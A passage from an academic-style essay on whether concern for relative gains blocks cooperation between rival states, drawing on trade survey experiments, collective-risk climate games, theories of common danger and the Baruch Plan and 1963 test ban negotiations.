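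*Trade in War* offers a reason why states keep trading with their enemies during a war. They consider how quickly the enemy can turn its gains from a product into military strength, and how much revenue they would lose by banning it. They ban a product when the enemy can convert its gains quickly and the lost revenue is small. Gains that convert slowly come too late to help the enemy on the battlefield, and losing a lot of revenue would damage the state's own long-term security.

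The argument extends Grieco's idea of convertibility to include how long a gain takes to become military power. A gain that takes ten years to produce weapons matters little to a government that expects its current war to end next year, but it may matter a good deal in peacetime, when the war a government fears could be ten years away. Trade between enemies during a war is therefore weaker evidence against relative-gains concerns than it looks, because states may worry less about slow gains once fighting has begun.

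### What Americans make of a partner's gain

Yeung and Quek describe a survey experiment from David Rousseau's *Motivations for choice* (2002). Rousseau asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small economic gains to the United States and major ones to another country. He randomly named the other country as Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Fear of attack does not explain that ordering, since Japan was an ally and Russia the former Cold War enemy. Rousseau concluded that the weight people put on relative gains varies with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation, and that many people apply other rules, such as equal shares. Because every respondent read about the same gap in gains, the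 experiment does not show how much the gap matters.

In 2001, Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro used twelve scenarios that varied whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, whether it was rich or poor, and whether the United States did relatively better or worse. A sizeable proportion of their American respondents were most supportive of trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy, roughly as Grieco's conditions for a high *k* would predict.

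Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, found much less concern about a partner's gains on average. In December 2013 they presented a trade policy to 2,350 people from a nationally representative panel of Americans. Some read that the United States would gain jobs and its partner lose them, some the reverse, and the rest that both would gain. When the United States gained, it made practically no difference to average support whether the partner gained or lost, with scores of 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. Americans cared a great deal about their own country's result. Support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained jobs, and only 22 per cent were in favour when one American lost a job and 1,000 foreigners gained one.

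The average combined two groups whose opposite preferences cancelled out. In a survey two to three months earlier, Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. People above the median liked the policy better when the partner country lost jobs, while people below it liked the policy better when both countries gained. The half of the sample who had said earlier that trade helps one country's employment and hurts the other's also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. This belief was almost uncorrelated with social dominance orientation.

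This second group may not have been weighing relative gains at all. Nearly everyone in it believed that trade helps other countries and hurts the United States, so when they read that both would gain, they may simply have doubted that the United States would. Mutz and Kim's checks also suggest this, since respondents thought the United States gained less when its partner gained too. Some of the apparent desire to stay ahead may therefore be doubt that one's own side is gaining.

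Yeung and Quek also objected that taking jobs away from the partner widens the American lead but hurts foreigners, so a respondent who likes the lead and dislikes the harm might show no reaction. In August 2018, during the tariff war between the United States and China, they recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents judged a proposal to lift import limits, which would benefit both countries' citizens. Others judged a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the other side. Some in each group also read that the partner's gains (or its losses, if limits were imposed) would be greater than the American gains. Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6.

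| Proposal and partner | Without the comparison | With the comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift limits, China gains more | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Lift limits, "Country X" gains more | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits, China loses more | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits, "Country X" loses more | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

The first row is the most direct evidence that citizens weigh what a rival gains. Yeung and Quek got a similar result after removing Republicans from the sample, so the concern is not confined to one party. The concern is also moderate, since support for lifting the limits fell when China gained more but on average stayed above the midpoint of 3.

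The fall was larger for China than for Country X, which suggests that rivalry strengthens the concern. But based on the reported statistics, the difference between the two falls is about 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.26, so it could be due to chance. The effect for Country X alone is also not significant at the usual threshold.

When the proposal hurt the other side, the extra sentence implied a wider American lead, yet support fell, even against China. In the China group, the share of people who cited concern for others to explain their answer rose by 16 percentage points, while mentions of retaliation did not rise. The sentence also implied that the policy would destroy more than it created, which may have put off some people who did not care much about either country's position.

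Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans. Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth?*, extended the work to Canada, which they chose as a less competitive society. They found that competitive attitudes strengthened people's preference for their own country's workers. Comparable experiments with Chinese respondents are hard to find, although American researchers ask about China more than any other partner. Yeung and Quek recommended repeating their study in other countries.

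### Fairness as a rival explanation

People might dislike a partner's larger gain because it seems unfair rather than because it seems dangerous. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In experiments across dozens of societies, people regularly reject lopsided offers, even though the other player's winnings pose no threat to them.

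Brutger and Rathbun (2021) applied the idea to trade in *Fair Share?*. An earlier working version, *Fair Play?* (2020), explains the design. They distinguished equality, where outcomes balance, from equity, where each side receives in proportion to what it put in. A leader might refuse a deal in which the United States cuts its barriers by 20 per cent and its partner by 10, yet accept one in which both cut by 5. Voters who reason this way compare concessions, which may not match the gains, because a country that lowers its own barriers usually benefits from cheaper imports.

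Brutger and Rathbun ran two survey experiments with several thousand Americans in total. The first varied how much each country conceded in a deal. Respondents supported equal concessions as strongly as a deal in which the United States conceded less, and rated the equal deal as fairer. A person who wanted the largest possible lead would have preferred the unequal deal. But respondents rated unequal deals as more unfair when the United States conceded more than when its partner did.

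The second experiment varied the trade balance and how productive each country's workers were. Respondents rated balanced trade between equally productive workers highest. They considered a U.S. surplus fairer when American workers were more productive, but they did not excuse a U.S. deficit even when American workers were less productive.

These results are evidence against a simple urge to get ahead, but less clearly against Grieco. A public that accepts an equal deal and resents only an unfavourable one behaves much like his defensive positionalists. It could also be reacting to unfairness, but unfairness should bother people whether it benefits Canada or China, while a security concern should grow with the partner's hostility. In Yeung and Quek's figures, support fell slightly when the partner was an unnamed country and more when it was China. Both motives could be at work, but the difference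 is uncertain enough that fairness alone could explain the results.

The two motives may also overlap within one person. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) reports that Americans who care about equality tend to support foreign policies that advance joint gains, while those who care about equity tend to support policies that maximise relative gains. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) re-analyses data from 2,674 white and Black respondents to Brutger and Rathbun's survey and argues that the two groups have different intuitions about fairness in trade. If so, a national average may combine quite different reactions to the same gap in gains.

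U.S. presidents talk about fairness when they defend trade policy. Brutger and Rathbun found 584 presidential references to "fair trade" between 1948 and the first Trump administration. Only 96 were specific enough to classify. In 88 of those, presidents complained about how other countries treated American goods, and in three, about the trade balance itself. This is consistent with a public that dislikes unequal treatment, but a president worried about a rival's growth would also have reason to use the same popular language.

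Reciprocity is another possibility. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), which uses three survey experiments set around the US–China trade war, argues that one country's protectionism makes people elsewhere less favourable to free trade with everyone, not only the offender. Neither Grieco's formula nor Powell's model predicts that reaction, because the other countries have gained nothing.

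### Which conditions from the models hold up

Convertibility has the best support. Countries at war ban trade in goods that will soon reach the battlefield but often keep trading in others, and American officials intervened over a fighter aircraft and satellites but left television to the market. Whether the partner is an ally or an enemy also matters, judging by trade among allies and survey respondents' reactions to wealthy enemies. But the Tokyo Round and American disputes with Japan suggest that, as Grieco expected, states worry about relative gains even with allies, unless lobbying or unfairness explains both cases. The evidence here for his claim that declining states are more sensitive to relative gains comes mainly from the American reaction to Japan, where decline coincided with lobbying and complaints about closed markets.

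The effect of the number of powers is less clear. Liberman's argument and the pattern that Gowa and Mansfield expected both fit Snidal's conclusion that relative gains matter most between two dominant rivals. But the twentieth century had only one long period of that kind, the Cold War, and it differed from earlier decades in many other ways.

Mosher raised the question of whether people compare gains in units or percentages. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian 2002) reports two Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. This gives some support to Mosher's assumption, though the evidence comes from individuals in a laboratory.

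None of these studies measures what the rival would lose in an attack, which Powell's model depends on. The survey experiments do not estimate *k* either, since asking whether people support a deal does not show how much of their own gain they would give up to keep a rival from gaining more.

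## Does a threat to everyone remove the concern?

Most of the evidence on relative gains comes from trade, where a country that rejects a good deal loses only some income. Rejecting a deal that would prevent a shared catastrophe does far more harm. Several theorists have argued that this harm is so great that rival states will eventually have to cooperate, and some expected this to lead to a world government.

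### Common danger and common interest

John Herz, a German-born political scientist working in the United States, made this case in the 1950s. He thought people had accepted the territorial state because it protected them. Its defended borders formed what he called a "hard shell" around the population. A bomber carrying a nuclear weapon could fly over that shell, so even the strongest state could no longer protect its people. Herz hoped governments would see this and treat the survival of humanity as part of their own national interest.

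Daniel Deudney built a general theory on the same idea in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that people who can easily destroy one another need some common restraint, and that the area that needs it grows as weapons reach further. Nuclear weapons extend it to the whole planet. Deudney wanted states to bind one another through arms control rather than form a world state, because a world state strong enough to keep the peace could also become a tyranny. Alexander Wendt had gone further in a 2003 article, "Why a World State Is Inevitable". He argued that anarchy tends to make war more and more destructive, which gives states a growing reason to accept a common authority, and that people's demand for recognition also pushes states toward one. He guessed that the process would take one or two centuries.

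The milder version has some support. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) points to bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, followed by Soviet-American arms agreements. These show that rivals can act on a common danger. But several of the bans covered places where neither side had many weapons to give up, so signing them gave the other side little advantage.

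The argument has two steps. First, a danger that no state can escape alone gives all states the same interest. Second, states with the same interest act on it together. Herz himself lost some confidence in the second step, conceding in a 1968 essay that the territorial state had proved tougher than he had expected.

### Waltz's objection

Waltz rejected the second step. In *Theory of International Politics* he granted that a strong sense of peril can make clear what the world has to achieve, but denied that it provides the means to achieve it. Global problems call for global solutions, he argued, and no global agency exists to provide them. "Necessities do not create possibilities", he wrote. The work therefore falls to the strongest states, which have to put their own preservation first because they can't rely on anyone else to secure it.

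One of his illustrations was a run on a bank. If only a few depositors withdraw their money, the bank survives, and every depositor may know this. But a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw before they do, so the bank can fail even though nobody wanted it to. A depositor who leaves her money in during the run loses her savings and does not save the bank.

This is a good reply to Wendt's claim of inevitability, but it is less useful for predicting whether rivals will cooperate in a given case. A bank run is a trust dilemma, because depositors who are confident that the others will leave their money in are content to do the same. A government can create that confidence by guaranteeing deposits, but states have to create it themselves, mostly by letting each other see what they are doing.

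Waltz also did not say how large a threat would have to be before a state accepted a rival's gain in order to escape it, but Grieco's formula gives a rough answer.

### How much danger outweighs a rival's gain

Suppose states A and B are considering an agreement that makes a catastrophe less likely. The catastrophe would cost each of them *L*. The agreement cuts the chance of it by *d* and costs each state *c*. It also gives B an extra gain, *G*, perhaps because B's industry will supply the equipment. A then gains *dL* − *c*, and B gains *dL* − *c* + *G*. The benefit of avoiding the catastrophe is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison and the gap between them is *G*. In Grieco's formula, a state's satisfaction is its own gain minus *k* times the gap, so A accepts when

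*dL* − *c* > *kG*

Suppose *L* is 1,000, *c* is 10 and *G* is 20. If the agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, it is worth 30 to A, or 20 after costs, and A accepts if *k* is below 1. If the agreement cuts the chance by only 1 point, it is worth 10 to A, equal to the cost. A then refuses if it has any concern about relative gains, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

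So the size of a catastrophe is a poor guide to whether rivals will cooperate against it. A's decision depends on how much of the danger this agreement removes. A state may reject a weak treaty against an enormous threat because the treaty reduces the danger too little to outweigh the advantage it gives a rival. A larger *L* does help if *d* stays the same. If each state would lose 100,000 in the catastrophe, cutting the risk by 3 percentage points is worth 3,000, and A accepts unless *k* is above about 149.

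A payment of 10 from B to A would close the gap, and A would then sign at any *k*, even if the agreement cuts the risk by only 1 point.

### The state that ignores its own ruin

A state that cares only about relative gains judges a deal by the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. In the example that difference is −20, whether the agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point or by 100. Such a state would refuse the agreement even if it prevented an otherwise certain disaster in which each side would lose 1,000, because equal losses leave the difference between them unchanged.

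Hardly any realist thinks states care only about relative gains. In Waltz's theory, states care about their position only as a means to survival. The case matters because some models assume it, including Snidal's when *r* is 1, and in those models a shared danger cannot promote cooperation between two states.

A state that cares only about relative gains would still care about an equal loss if it measured its position as a ratio. Suppose A has 2,000 units and B has 4,000, and a disaster costs each of them 1,000. A falls from half of B's size to a third, so A has a reason to prevent the disaster and B has a reason to let it happen. If a third state, C, would escape the disaster, A and B would both lose ground to C, and preventing the disaster would improve their position relative to C.

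### When a state still refuses

The basic example assumes that A believes the danger is real, that both states are equally exposed to it, and that carrying out the agreement is safe. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, using the same invented numbers.

| What changes | A's gain | B's gain | A accepts if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| A believes in only half of the risk reduction | 5 | 25 | 0.25 |
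| The catastrophe would cost B 2,000 | 20 | 70 | 0.4 |
| A has a 1% risk of losing 1,000 during implementation | 10 | 40 | 0.33 |

Doubt about the danger most reduces A's willingness to cooperate. Halving A's estimate of *d* cuts its gain by three quarters, because the cost of 10 stays the same. A may wonder whether B is exaggerating the danger to get the deal. Delay also reduces A's gain, while B's extra gain may arrive at once. If the catastrophe is thirty years away and A discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, a benefit of 30 shrinks to about 12, and A accepts only if *k* is below about 0.12.

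When a disaster would hurt one state more than another, preventing it gives the more vulnerable state a relative gain. If the catastrophe would hurt B twice as much as A, prevention alone would benefit B by 30 more than A. A would then refuse at a *k* above 0.67, even if the agreement gave B no other advantage. If A were the more vulnerable state, it would gain more than B from the example agreement and would sign however much it cared about its relative position.

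An agreement can also leave one side vulnerable while the parties carry it out. A may have to dismantle equipment before B does, or admit inspectors who learn things that would help B in a war. The danger may last only a few months, but A can't recover if B exploits it successfully. Inspection is the institutionalists' usual remedy for cheating, but it doesn't solve this problem when inspection is what makes A vulnerable. Small, simultaneous steps would help more.

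The last difficulty arises when A fears B's gain almost as much as the catastrophe. Powell's approach, in which states worry about a gap only because of what a rival could do with it, helps analyse this case. Suppose B's extra gain makes it more likely that B will one day dominate A, and A considers domination as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 in either case. The agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and leaves A with a gain of 20 after costs. A will still refuse it if B's advantage raises the chance of domination by more than 2 percentage points, because the expected loss would exceed 20.

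A bigger catastrophe does not necessarily overcome this fear. If A rates catastrophe and domination as equally bad, at 100,000 each, the cost of 10 hardly matters, and A signs if the agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the risk of domination. Americans who said "better dead than red" during the Cold War rated the two outcomes in roughly this way. Someone who agrees with them can accept every scientific claim about the danger and still refuse the agreement.

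### Collective-risk experiments

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that tested part of this. Each player in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, each player lost all of it with a probability that everyone knew in advance. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

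If everyone pays an equal share, each player contributes €20 and keeps €20 for certain. The second column of the table shows a player's expected payoff if nobody contributes.

| Chance of losing everything | Average result of giving nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, failing made sense because a player who gave nothing could expect to keep more. At 50 per cent, contributing and giving nothing had the same average payoff. At 90 per cent, contributing was worth five times as much as giving nothing, yet half of the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. These players had no rivals to worry about and no doubts about the danger. They failed because of free-riding, as each hoped that the others would pay more.

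Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied inequality using the same target and a 50 per cent risk. They recruited 240 students at the University of Magdeburg. A computer made the first three rounds of contributions. In half the groups it took €2 a round from everyone, and in the others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. The unequal groups therefore started the remaining seven rounds with three "rich" players with €40 each and three "poor" players with €28 each. Players in some groups could also announce non-binding plans for what they would give.

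| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each cell, only large differences are informative, and chance could easily produce the difference between 5 and 2. Announcements helped most where players started unequal, but the evidence for that is also fairly weak.

The payoffs explain why inequality made success harder. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would keep €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody gave anything more. A poor player would keep €14, the same as the average without further giving, so this obvious agreement would benefit only the rich players. A poor player with any concern about relative gains would refuse it, like state A when the agreement cut the risk by only 1 point. But a poor player who cared only about money would have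 no reason to accept it either, so the failures are not evidence of relative-gains concerns.

In the unequal groups that reached the target, rich players paid more in the later rounds until each player had contributed about €20 in total. The rich players ended up with roughly what they could have expected from doing nothing, and the poor players took almost all of the gain. Players who wanted to protect their lead would not have done that. In the groups that failed, the rich players contributed €12.83 each in total and the poor players €18.17. When asked afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich players agreed that the rich should contribute more.

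### When nobody knows where the edge is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked how uncertainty affects cooperation. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

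In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew both the size of the loss and the threshold for preventing it. All ten avoided it when only the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20. None did when the threshold was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, whether or not the loss was also uncertain. Of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold, 16 bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain.

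If the threshold is known and a player's nine partners each buy 15 chips, she knows that her own 15 will decide the outcome. They cost her €6 and save her €15, so the game is a trust dilemma. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays her €0.05, but it may cost her €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The game therefore becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they would all be better off if everyone bought more, but each is better off buying less.

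When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed group targets averaging about 166 chips, more than when they knew the threshold, but then bought only about 77.

Doubt about how bad a catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation as long as everyone expected it to be bad, but doubt about how much effort would prevent it destroyed cooperation, even though every player knew the danger was real. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that a known threshold for catastrophic climate change would deter free-riding, but that the actual threshold is not known.

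Two groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one person bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged. Such a player ends up poorer than by cooperating but richer than the rest of the group. Cooperation leaves everyone with €32.50, while a player who buys nothing when the other nine buy 15 chips each ends up with €22.75 and the others with €16.75. In Grieco's formula, *k* measures how much a player cares about relative gains, and only a player with a *k* above about 1.6 would prefer the second result. Barrett and Dannenberg did not measure *k*, but 98 per cent of players kept their pledges when the threshold was known, which suggests that few anonymous students care about their position that much.

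### Adding rivalry

The players in these games were anonymous students with no history of conflict, and they had nothing to fear from each other because nobody could use an extra €6 to take the rest of a partner's money. The experiments therefore test free-riding and disputes over shares much better than they test the concern that Waltz and Grieco described. Tavoni and colleagues also warn that countries differ in how much they stand to lose from climate change, whereas all their players faced the same risk.

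Motives do make a difference in these games. Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*, surveyed players after a climate game. Players who said they had tried to earn as much as possible gave less to the common fund, while those who said they had thought the target attainable and aimed for it gave more. The second result fits a trust dilemma, but players in successful groups could also have remembered being more optimistic than they were.

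Governments negotiate on behalf of voters, who may prefer a tough negotiator. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues let groups elect representatives to play the collective-risk game for them and vote them out between games. Groups tended to elect selfish players. These representatives gave little and held firm, and the fairer players made up nearly all of the shortfall to avoid the disaster. Everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained most.

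This is close to the situation realists worry about, in which the partner that contributes least comes out ahead, yet the players still cooperated. The fairer players could tolerate being exploited because they lost only money by falling behind. A state would have a better reason to let the group miss its target if it expected the selfish partner to turn its larger gain into weapons.

Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a later experiment by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti in which some groups of six suffered simulated extreme events during the game. Even repeated damage did not reliably strengthen cooperation. This gives little support to Herz's hope that governments would learn from the danger itself, although a deduction from a student's budget is much milder than a real disaster.

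A human enemy seems to motivate people more than an impersonal threat does. *Effects of social vs asocial threats on group cooperation* found that members of a group cooperated more with each other when the threat came from a hostile group than when it was impersonal, such as a natural disaster or an epidemic, especially when the risk was low. Participants were equally willing to manipulate how serious either kind of threat looked. If this carries over to governments, a minister will find it easier to raise money to counter a rival than to counter a danger both countries face, and foreign governments will have some reason to discount her warnings about either.

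The experiment was about cooperation within a group competing against another group. Two rival countries facing an asteroid would instead have to cooperate with each other. The common-danger argument requires people to see everyone on Earth as their group, without an outside enemy to unite them.

### Why great powers seldom treat threats to humanity as emergencies

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears tried to explain this historically. He accepted the common-danger argument as a description of what states need. In articles whose abstracts appear in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he argued that humanity's capacity to destroy itself makes self-help and the balance of power unreliable ways to survive, and that national security thinking could make such threats worse. In his University of Toronto dissertation, defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023),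 he asked why states nevertheless fail to act.

*Chinese Macrosecuritization* takes its central term from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s. In this theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, and the audience accepts that it justifies extraordinary measures. For example, a government might securitize terrorism and win support for emergency powers. Macrosecuritization is the same process on a scale larger than one state. What is said to be under threat is something like humanity, civilization or nature, to use the paper's examples.

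Sears argued that macrosecuritization depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. No world body has the authority to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf or the strength to act on one, so the great powers decide. Each can see a new danger as a threat to humanity, which calls for joint restraint, or as a threat to the nation, which calls for getting ahead of the rival. Sears thought the choice depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic groups on each side have, and what leaders believe about the threat. He concluded that macrosecuritization fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

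That conclusion resembles the acceptance condition, with fear of the Other in place of *kG* and fear of the catastrophe in place of *dL* − *c*. The formula takes *k* and *d* as fixed before the state decides, but Sears explained where the two fears come from. In his account, generals, scientists and industries compete to persuade the government that one danger is larger than the other, so two states in the same position could reach different answers. This makes his theory more realistic but harder to refute, because almost any outcome can be attributed to whichever argument won at home.

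In a separate paper, Sears compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, and found that only the United States, Russia and China have the material capacity to destroy humanity. Snidal found that relative-gains concerns matter less as the number of states grows. If Sears is right, the governments whose restraint matters most are too few for that effect to help much, and they worry mostly about one another.

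The dissertation examines attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. Global Policy's tribute *Nathan Sears* casts doubt on whether the convention was a success, though it is the obvious candidate for one. Washington and Moscow agreed to ban a whole class of weapons in the middle of the Cold War, but the convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing.

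American support for the ban also has a simpler explanation than a shared fear for humanity. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the negotiations ended, and his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. In the acceptance condition, that makes *G* close to zero. A state that doesn't expect its rival to gain much from a ban can support it without being very afraid of the catastrophe.

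Other scholars doubt that rivalry is the main obstacle. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied debates about atomic energy in the 1940s and about climate between 1987 and 1992. They argue that anyone who takes a threat to humanity seriously ends up challenging the system of sovereign states, which policy makers belong to and want to keep. Policy makers therefore tend to "eternalize" the threat, coming to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. On this view, doubt about the danger comes partly from the political system, and better science would not remove it.

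Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that nuclear weapons have become part of how the states that own them see themselves, which makes those states reluctant to disarm. If so, a state might keep its weapons even if its rivals no longer threatened it. Lewis-Jones still recommends repairing relations between the great powers, so Lewis-Jones and Sears differ little on that point.

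Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy of security for all humanity would protect people or extend the reach of the powerful. This question matters especially for rivals, because a government that says it is acting for humanity is usually also asking another government to give something up. The second government will want to know who carries out the inspections and which weapons the first intends to keep.

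## Did the danger of nuclear war overcome it between the United States and the Soviet Union?

The Soviet government faced both of those questions in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take control of atomic energy. The two governments negotiated about nuclear weapons many times over the next forty years. The danger of nuclear war was present each time, but which side stood to gain more from an agreement kept changing.

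### Inspection first or disarmament first?

The American proposal began as a State Department report, which Under Secretary Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of a public power agency, oversaw in early 1946. The scientists and businessmen who wrote it doubted that inspectors could catch a state determined to build a bomb in secret. They suggested that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any other such plant would then be a clear warning.

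The planners considered relative position from the start. One of their conditions was that a country such as the United States should still be "relatively secure" compared with any other if the plan collapsed (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the planners also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries so that no state would have a head start after a breakdown. Acheson (1946), in his covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, wrote that the United States would release its knowledge in stages and keep the design of the bomb until last. He estimated that the first disclosures might save an industrially capable rival as much as one year out of five. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work.

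President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed that states outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. *Negotiating International Control*, the Department of Energy's history of the talks, reports that he would consider measures to check compliance only after the ban was in place and that he wanted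 to keep the veto.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The authority surveys uranium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later steps | The authority takes over mines and plants, and the United States shares more of its knowledge | States pass laws to punish violators |
| Last steps | The United States gives up its bombs | States consider how to check compliance |
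| Ahead if the plan collapses early | United States | Soviet Union |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after learning about Soviet uranium and given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have had no bombs after three months and no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building any.

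Small, simultaneous steps are the usual answer to this problem, but they were harder to arrange here because the United States could rebuild any bombs it gave up, while the Soviet Union could not take back its secrets once the Americans knew them. Even after either plan had eliminated every bomb, only the United States would have had engineers who had already built one.

Fear of cheating explains much of the American position. Baruch warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The UN Commission found that a ban alone could not protect the states that obeyed it, according to a Soviet telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946). But the United States would probably have refused Gromyko's plan even if it had trusted Moscow completely. The American army was going home, and officials believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. A ban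 that everyone kept would have left the Soviet Union ahead in Europe, so the United States was concerned about relative gains as well as cheating.

The Soviet government did dislike inspection. In July, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko thought the Americans had greatly exaggerated its importance. In October, another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told an aide to Baruch privately that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. But cables in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had told him that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing the subject, so Stalin may only have wanted a better argument. Americans had reservations too. In an internal memorandum,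 the State Department (1946) recorded one office's view that the United States might not want "unhampered inspection" of its military sites and factories.

The strongest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Smith (1946) had already reported from Moscow that April, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, that the Soviet leaders probably felt they could wait until they had atomic weapons of their own. If so, rearranging the plan's stages would not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have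 saved it.

Stalin's decision is partly consistent with the relative-gains explanation, though, because it reflected concern about the Soviet Union's position relative to the United States. He started the crash programme just after the United States had used the bomb, and he wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from being the only country to have it.

The danger was also not really shared yet. An atomic war in 1946 would have destroyed Soviet cities and left American ones standing. Most American officials expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for many years. Stimson had warned in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the Soviet Union might need only four years to get the bomb, and that its attitude when it did mattered more than the length of the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, almost exactly four years after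 Hiroshima. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race. In terms of the acceptance condition, both governments thought an agreement would give the other side a large advantage and remove little danger.

The Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it from going further. By January 1952 the Soviet Union was proposing that the ban and the inspections begin at the same time, according to an American government chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. That should have settled the argument about which came first, but the deadlock continued, partly because the Soviet Union still wanted strict limits on what the inspectors could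 do.

### A treaty that left both arsenals intact

By the early 1960s both countries had hydrogen bombs and missiles to carry them, and a nuclear war would have devastated both. They came close to one in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months the two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests and does not limit the number of weapons, so neither the United States, which then had about 28,000 warheads, nor the Soviet Union, which had about 4,000, had to give up any. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

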